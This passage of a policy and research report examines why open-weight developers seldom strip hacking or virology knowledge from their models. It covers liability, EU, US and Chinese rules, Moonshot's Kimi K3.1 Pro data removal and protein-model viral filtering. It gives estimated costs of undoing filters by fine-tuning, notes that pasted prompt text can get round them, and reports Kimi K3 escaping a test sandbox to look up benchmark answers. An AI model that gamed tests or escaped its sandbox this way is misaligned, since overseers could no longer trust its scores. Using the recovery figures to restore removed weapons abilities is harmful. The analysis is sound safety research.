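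Staying silent about misuse is becoming a less effective way for developers to avoid scrutiny, however, at least for hacking. Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3 did not mention misuse, but the British and American governments published their own assessment of the model's hacking ability. When Moonshot cut that ability in K3.1 Pro, Reuters reported the change. Governments publish no comparable series of reports ranking open models by their knowledge of pathogens, so a developer that filtered out hazardous biology would get less attention for it.

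### Liability

Developers probably have little fear at present that victims will sue them, which might otherwise be a reason to remove hazardous knowledge. Casper and colleagues note that open models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes across several countries, which makes it harder to decide who is accountable for a harm. For example, one person might strip out a model's refusals, a second might merge the result with another model and upload it, and a third might use the merged model in an attack. A victim would have to find out which model the attacker used before arguing about who was at fault.

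American legislators have proposed changes that would make suits easier. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that included a duty of care for AI companies. Under such a duty, a court would typically ask whether the developer had taken reasonable precautions. Given the published estimates of what filtering costs, a developer would find it harder to excuse leaving it out of a very capable model, but could strengthen its defence by showing that most of the industry also leaves it out.

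A second proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That seems to apply more clearly when an AI agent breaks into a network on its own initiative than when a criminal downloads a model and tells it to break in. Unless the final wording covers deliberate misuse by strangers, the Act would give open-weight developers little reason to remove weapons knowledge.

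### The EU's rules

Safeguards built into a model's weights have a small legal advantage over licence restrictions under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, but it exempts open-source models from some of them. To qualify, as LexBlog explains, a developer must let people obtain the model without payment, use it for any purpose, adapt it and pass it on. A licence that forbade weapons work might therefore put the exemption at risk, while removing the knowledge from the model would not, because the licence would still allow any use.

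The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Orrick's *The EU AI Act Open Source Exceptions* (2024). The usual approximation for training computation, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives a sense of which models this covers:

- The *Deep Ignorance* models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, so each took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, more than 400 times below the threshold.
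- A model that uses 100 billion parameters on each token and trains on 24 trillion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above it.

Small research models fall below the threshold, but the largest open models probably do not. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the European Commission can also change the threshold as models improve.

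Providers above the threshold must assess and reduce systemic risks. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* lists lowering the barriers to chemical or biological weapons among these risks. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet their duties. Its safety chapter calls for safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, and gives filtering training data as one example. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance another way and may face closer scrutiny, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models* (2025). Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI committed to the Code.

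These rules come closest to the penalty in the payoff example, because they apply to every large provider that offers its model in the EU, wherever the company is based. They require a provider to reduce the risk but let it choose how, and it could argue that its marginal risk is too small to need a filter. The documents Casper and colleagues reviewed can't show whether the rules work, because the duties began only about ten weeks before the researchers chose their sample, and several of the documents are older than the duties.

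Some people think the EU is regulating the wrong thing. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* compares limiting the inherent risk of a model to limiting the inherent risk of an electric motor, which would produce only useless motors. The comparison works for general abilities such as writing code, but it is weaker for a narrow subject such as hazardous biology, which developers can filter out with little loss of other abilities. The usual alternative, regulating what people do with a model, is difficult when they run it in private.

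### American and Chinese proposals

The United States has no federal law that requires any of these safeguards. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills before Congress as of 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to test advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring approval before release. The FRONTIER Act has no binding safety standards. The power to block releases would give developers a direct reason to remove dangerous abilities, since a model that fails the test would earn nothing. It would affect American companies most, because a Chinese developer could still publish its weights at home, and Americans would find copies.

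California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws address weak disclosure more than the cost of safeguards. A company that has to publish its safety practices can't stay silent as easily as the developers in Casper and colleagues' review did.

China's proposal is the most closely tied to hacking. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published draft export controls that include 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating or altering malicious code and restrict exports of AI tools that help find software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). One reason the commerce ministry gave was that AI that writes and modifies malicious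 software by itself could threaten critical infrastructure, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports.

The draft would also restrict large models as such. The Chinese journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists three conditions, any one of which is enough for a model's core technology to be covered: at least 10²⁶ operations of computing, at least two trillion parameters, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. Kimi K3 meets the second condition. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but meets the third.

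Open-weight developers would still be treated generously. The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source release, so 荣 expects no real restriction on the open versions of either model. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that new open releases would get automatic licences, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release by 22 October, six days after the draft appeared.

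How strong a reason this gives a developer to cut hacking data depends on how officials classify a general-purpose model that can write working exploits, which the press accounts don't make clear. If officials treat it as prohibited "malicious code generation" technology, the developer may have to remove the skill to publish the model at all. If the prohibition covers only specialised attack tools, the developer can register, get a licence and leave the skill in. A cautious company might remove it anyway until the rule is clear, especially as registration became compulsory for some transfers on the day the draft came out. The draft gives developers no similar reason to remove knowledge of viruses.

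### Permission to keep publishing

Open-weight developers depend on governments continuing to allow open release, and a serious attack could end that. Özcan and colleagues argue that a single major misuse might turn public opinion against openness altogether. Casper and colleagues also think better safeguards would help preserve the benefits of open models by preventing a backlash. Such an attack is now plausible. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), which Casper co-wrote, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to one.

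This incentive has the same weakness as the 5 units in the payoff example, because all open-weight developers share it. A ban after an attack that used one company's model would apply to every developer, including the careful ones, so each company would like the others to be careful.

Governments can give each company its own incentive by deciding company by company who may publish. Chinese officials considered something close to this. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that from June 2026 they held private talks on limiting foreign access to the country's best models, with options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. Companies had a lot to lose, since downloadable weights have helped Chinese models win users abroad. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data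 and Chip Technology* reports that people in the industry warned regulators about tighter controls.

The October draft was much milder towards open models than the strictest of those options, and ChinaTechNews does not mention any requirement that DeepSeek or MiniMax remove hazardous knowledge to complete their registration. The policy could still tighten. Webster points out that Xi Jinping called in July for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable, and judges that the government has not yet settled how to balance the two. A company planning its next model has to guess what the rules will be when the model is ready, and it would be in a safer position under most of the possible rules if it had already removed the most alarming ability.

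### Developers who acted without being compelled

Taken literally, the claim that developers have no reason to act is false. OpenAI is the clearest counterexample. It filtered gpt-oss's training data, delayed the release in July 2025 for more testing, used computing power to attack its own model and published a result that made its filter look weak, though no law required any of this.

OpenAI was unusually well placed to do all this, though. It earns its money from closed models, so a slightly worse free model did it little harm, and it already had filters from GPT-4o. A disaster traced to gpt-oss would also have hurt its main business. When removal does a developer little harm and a disaster would hurt it badly, the payoff example predicts removal even if a rival doesn't cooperate.

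Z.ai had a weaker reason to act and did less. It said publicly that GLM-5.3's hacking ability had advanced faster than expected during post-training, but after the two-week delay it released a model that could still build complete attacks. A short delay was a small burden, and it let Z.ai show concern while keeping the ability that set its model apart. This is roughly what one would expect from a company that cares somewhat about its reputation and expects no penalty.

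This explanation fits Moonshot less well, because open models are its main product and it advertises their coding ability. Its decision to cut hacking data came eight days after China's draft controls. The draft was not yet law, so it did not compel Moonshot to act, but it may have given the company an incentive.

The incentive argument can be made to fit any of these cases, since one can always find a reason a company might have had. It is more useful for predicting where safeguards will appear first. It predicts that developers will remove hacking skill before biology knowledge, because governments test open models for hacking and publish the scores, and because China's draft names hacking tools. Moonshot's choice fits this prediction, but OpenAI's does not. OpenAI concentrated on biology, which its own safety policy singled out, a year before any of these pressures existed.

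## Releases that removed hazardous data: Kimi K3.1 Pro and open biology models

Some developers have removed hazardous data from open-weight models although no law required it, and how they did so helps explain why most others haven't. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an especially useful case because Moonshot built the model both with and without the removed data and published a score for each. The other useful case is a group of much smaller models that work with proteins and DNA, whose developers began leaving out virus data well before Moonshot removed its hacking data.

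### What Moonshot removed, and at which stage

Press accounts differ on the most important detail of the Kimi removal, which is where in the training process Moonshot removed the hacking material. Constantin writes only that Moonshot removed it from training. Reuters reports that Moonshot removed it from the "training corpus" and the reinforcement-learning environments, which could suggest a pretraining filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

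According to Maier's more precise account of the announcement, Moonshot had noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as the company scaled up post-training. Moonshot had not set out to teach the model to hack. It traced the rise to security-related content in the general mid-training data and security tasks mixed into the reinforcement learning. It then removed the security material from both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

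Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have the same pretraining as Kimi K3, since Moonshot AI describes it as a post-trained version of that model. K3's launch material did not mention a safety filter, so whatever K3 learned about computer security from its pretraining text is probably still in K3.1 Pro.

It is less clear why a "post-trained version" of a finished model had mid-training data to filter. One possible explanation is a change in the network. According to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, K3.1 Pro replaces some of K3's full-attention layers, which relate each token to all the earlier ones, with cheaper layers that look at only some of them. A model with altered layers normally needs more training on ordinary text before it works well again, so Moonshot may have added another mid-training phase. Alternatively, Moonshot may have started from a version of K3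 from before its mid-training. The difference matters because in the first case the model would already have learned from K3's unfiltered mid-training data.

Moonshot's stated reason, quoted by Reuters, is that it does not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier adds that the company considers K3.1 Pro weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months, and wants hacking abilities to spread gradually. Moonshot never meant to remove these abilities completely, and argues that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

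### A gap of about two tasks

Moonshot measured the effect on xdev-bench-hard, its own unpublished test. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) describes the tasks, which reproduce real flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the Exim mail server and JavaScriptCore, a web-code engine. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It must write an exploit that runs code of its choice in an isolated environment, then retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. It passes a task if it succeeds at least once in three attempts.

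Constantin reports four scores. The last column of the table is a calculation and does not come from Moonshot.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, built without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

All four percentages exactly fit a test of 21 tasks, and any other test with fewer than 200 tasks could produce them only if its number of tasks were a multiple of 21. If there were 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the data was removed. Two equally capable models would often differ by that much on such a short test, so the scores are weak evidence that the removal had any effect. A longer test would make the evidence stronger, but even with 63 tasks the gap would be only six.

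Allowing three attempts may also make the effect look smaller. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the two builds would succeed on about 54% and 43% of single attempts. But an attacker can try again, so the score over several attempts is more relevant.

Maier calls this comparison of filtered and unfiltered builds rare and worth having. Moonshot made both builds by the same recipe, which is a much better design than OpenAI's. OpenAI had no unfiltered copy of gpt-oss and had to compare it with a different model. The main weakness of Moonshot's comparison is that the test appears to have been small.

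Antipov warns that the 81% does not mean Kimi can break into eight programs out of ten. The tasks were prepared in advance, the model had a rough indication of where to look, and the test set no strict limit on time or output length. No one had independently confirmed Moonshot's figures when it announced them.

### Why the score rose so far anyway

Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have scored 57 points higher than K3. The removal reduced that gain by less than ten points, or about a sixth.

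According to Antipov, Moonshot says that better programming and bug-finding and longer sequences of actions improve a model's hacking even when nobody trains it to hack. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss makes this plausible, because that model's hacking failures came mostly from poor working habits, and K3.1 Pro improved in this area. 问舟 cites Agent Arena, which ranks models by their performance in people's real working sessions. On the reliability of the commands a model runs, K3 was 4.5% below average and K3.1 Pro was 7.9% above it, the best result for any open model.

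Small improvements of this kind compound in exploit writing because every step has to work. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its attempts. At 98% per step, it completes 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. As this invented example shows, a general gain in reliability could more than double a hacking score without any new security knowledge.

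The other likely reason is the security knowledge left over from K3's pretraining. The published scores don't show which reason matters more. If it is the leftover knowledge, filtering the data before pretraining would have achieved much more. If it is general programming skill, even that filter would have achieved less than hoped, and the developer would have to make the model worse at coding to make it worse at hacking. Either way, Moonshot's result suggests that filtering only the later stages of training is not enough.

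### After the weights came out

Moonshot promised to release the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported them on Hugging Face on 5 November. Outsiders can now rerun the hacking tests and fine-tune the model to see how quickly it regains the missing skill, but as of early December nobody is known to have published such a test. Antipov noted at the announcement that it was unknown how hard the skill would be to restore, and that Moonshot had offered no independent evidence that its method would last.

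The model's size is one obstacle for an attacker. 问舟 puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed. Just holding the uncompressed weights takes 70 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $4 per chip-hour that is $280 an hour, which a security company could easily pay. Training may cost less than expected for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, because K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of them on each token. Scaling up the $50 attack on *Deep Ignorance* by the parameters used per token gives a cost of about $750, while scaling by total parameters gives $20,000. The real figure is probably in between, since an attacker has to rent enough chips to hold the whole model.

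A fine-tuning test would also matter less here than for a stricter filter. Retraining that only undid the removal would raise the share of tasks the released model solves from 81% to about 90%, so someone who wants a working exploit would have little reason to do it. An attacker could train the model beyond that point, as Antipov points out, but that is possible with any open model.

### How the Kimi case fits the five explanations

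Moonshot's decision weakens the claim that safeguards cost too much, at least for those applied late in training. The company made a second build of one of the largest open models and announced it three months after K3. However, it did not go back and filter the pretraining text, a choice that a developer worried about spoiling an expensive pretraining run would also make.

This case most strongly supports the view that safeguards remove useful abilities. Moonshot protected the coding skill it advertises, and most of the model's hacking skill remained too. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, so a filtered model can still be excellent at programming. Without the unfiltered build's score on the same test, it is unclear whether the removal reduced coding ability at all.

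Marginal risk seems to have influenced how much data Moonshot removed. The unfiltered build would have scored higher than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's test, while the released one scored just below it. The gap is perhaps one task, so this may be a coincidence, but it fits the company's stated aim of not pushing the frontier. Developers usually cite marginal risk as a reason to do nothing, whereas Moonshot used it to decide how much to remove. A limit set this way rises whenever another company releases a stronger model, a weakness that Wallace and colleagues warned about. Moonshot also compares K3.1 Pro with closed models, whose public versions have safeguards that a downloaded model lacks.

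The timing complicates the explanation from incentives. China published its draft export controls eight days before Moonshot's announcement, which is hardly enough time to train a filtered build on this scale. Moonshot must have decided earlier, although it may have known the controls were coming, since Chinese officials had been discussing them in private since June. It also had other reasons to worry about its image. Constantin recalls that K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, and that the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. A modest, well-publicised reduction in hacking skill would be worthwhile for such a company.

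This case gives mixed support to the view that the methods are not ready. Moonshot found a method it could use on a very large model, but the model could still solve four-fifths of the test afterward.

### Viral data in open biology models

Biological foundation models learn from protein or DNA sequences rather than text. Scientists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein or to design new proteins and genomes. Maiwald and colleagues note that such models could also help someone design a dangerous new pathogen. Developers usually publish the weights, and the models are much smaller than leading chatbots, so others can easily retrain them.

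Leaving viral data out of training has become the usual safeguard for open biology models. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Its developers found that this made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but only slightly worse on other proteins.

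These releases could not show how hard the safeguard is to undo. In 2025 Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes that its developers had excluded from its training data, and some of its dual-use abilities improved. But no unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the lost ability came back. To allow this comparison, Maiwald and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the same models from scratch for their October 2026 study.

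### How the protein study worked

Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. Proteins are chains of smaller units called amino acids, and the models train by predicting hidden amino acids in these chains. Each model trained on about 315 billion tokens.

The four filters were nested. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the training entries. The next removed proteins from all viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the third removed all viral proteins. The strictest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resembled viral ones, for a total of 4.8% of the entries. Wider filters reduced performance on viral proteins more, but not in proportion to the data removed. The strictest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, and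 its effect on the models with 650 million parameters was about 1.6 times as large.

The researchers then tested how well each model predicted hidden amino acids, how well it ranked the effects of mutations that laboratories had measured, and how well its internal activity revealed which distant parts of a protein touch when the chain folds. They fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins to see when each one caught up with an unfiltered model of the same size.

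### A selective loss that grew with size

Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins but barely changed their performance on non-viral proteins. On these, filtered and unfiltered models of every size predicted hidden amino acids about equally well, and after filtering the largest model was 0.6 percentage points better at predicting which parts of a protein touch.

Filtering viruses out of the training data reduced performance on viral proteins more with each increase in model size. From the smallest to the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 when the training data included viruses, but by only 0.071 when it did not. On non-viral proteins, both kinds of model gained about 0.23. Rathi and Radford had found that filtering also set larger language models back further than smaller ones.

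Among viral families with enough test sequences to judge, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the increase in prediction errors in the largest model. For viral proteins, filtering also worsened predictions of "fitness", a measure of how well a protein does its job, more than predictions of stability. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that some kinds of prediction carry over better than others from non-viral proteins. Stability depends largely on physics that all proteins share, so a model can learn much of it without training on viral proteins.

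### What it took to undo the filter

Fine-tuning restored nearly all of the lost ability at every model size. The table shows the losses on viral proteins after the researchers removed all viral data, and the computing needed to restore the prediction of hidden amino acids after the strictest filter. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Maiwald and colleagues published the dollar range for the largest model, and the two smaller dollar figures come from applying the same price to the computing they reported.

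| Parameters | Change in mutation-effect correlation | Change in predicting contacts | Computing to recover | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | No significant change | −1.6 points | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | −0.068 | −1.7 points | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | −0.124 | −2.8 points | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

The highest cost, $79, pays for about 20 hours on one H100 chip. Pretraining the largest model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs by the usual approximation, so undoing the filter needed less than half a percent of that. The ability to predict the effects of mutations came back sooner, after 4.8–7.1 exaFLOPs in the largest model, or roughly $16–23. This ability is probably closer to what a designer of viruses would want.

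In the 650-million-parameter models, restoring performance on the group that includes pathogens of concern took roughly $4–6 of computing. Performance on influenza A proteins had already recovered by the first measurement, which puts the cost at about $2 or less. The most expensive group to restore was a mix of unclassified viruses and phages, which infect bacteria and are a much smaller worry.

The recovered models were also as good a starting point for further training as the unfiltered ones. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest recovered model on laboratory measurements, its correlation on viral proteins left out of those measurements came within 0.001 of the unfiltered model's. Training the largest filtered model only on measurements of non-viral proteins restored part of the ability, raising its average viral correlation from 0.141 to 0.214 and closing 63% of its original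 gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model gained more from the same training, so it stayed ahead.

These results come from one training run per model and a single design, and the training was shorter than the original ESM-2's. The damage from filtering was still growing when training stopped, so a fully trained model might lose more and be harder to repair. But the researchers tried only one kind of attack, and an easier one may exist. They also measured how well a model handles viral proteins, not how much it would help someone cause harm.

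Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not enough by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. They see some promise in controlling data, because their models relied on proteins from a viral family to learn to predict that family's hidden amino acids well, and did not readily learn this from other families. If governments restricted data on a few dangerous families, as some researchers have proposed, models trained without it would probably be weaker on those families and largely unaffected elsewhere. But this would work only for data that is not yet public, and most of the relevant protein sequences are already public.

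### Why biology models and chatbots differ

The biology releases count against the view that developers are waiting for better methods. Developers filtered the training data for ESM3-open and Evo 2 before anyone had measured how long the effect would last in such models, and reversing it in ESM-2 turned out to take few resources. Doubts about durability evidently do not always stop a developer from using a safeguard. They may matter more to a chatbot company that expects journalists and rivals to attack its claims.

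One reason for the difference is that developers of biology models get labels almost for free. Protein databases record which organism each sequence came from, so a developer can look up viral sequences and remove them, then use standard software to find their close relatives. Chatbot developers have no such records. This supports the part of the cost explanation about labels and expert time.

The biology models' users also lose less from data removal. Someone designing an enzyme for a detergent does not need the model to understand retroviruses, and the protein study found no real loss on non-viral proteins. Virologists do lose an ability they use, but they can restore it for less than $100 if they know how to fine-tune a model. Removing virology knowledge from a chatbot would have much the same effect, but removing hacking skill would risk weakening its coding ability.

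The marginal-risk argument explains little about the biology models. The developers of ESM3-open and Evo 2 left out viral data even though they could have argued that doing so would change nothing, since Maiwald and colleagues point out that other protein models handle viral proteins better than ESM-2 does. The developers may have thought their models were capable enough to add something new, or found the filter so easy to apply that there was no reason to skip it. There is also little sign of commercial pressure for or against filtering, since general users don't choose an assistant by how well it predicts viral mutations.

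The most important difference may be the source of the dangerous ability. The protein models needed training on a viral family's own proteins to predict that family well, and the strictest filter cut the largest model's average correlation on viral proteins by nearly half. Kimi's hacking skill seems to have come largely from general programming and long practice with tools, and its score on Moonshot's test fell by only about a tenth when the company removed the security material. Hazardous biology in a chatbot is probably closer to the protein case, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* seemed unable to infer the missing facts from the rest of their training data.

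Users can also get around a data filter in a chatbot by pasting the missing text into the prompt, which isn't possible with ordinary protein models. Maiwald and colleagues expect a similar weakness in newer protein models that look up related sequences as they run, because a user could supply the viral proteins the developer left out.
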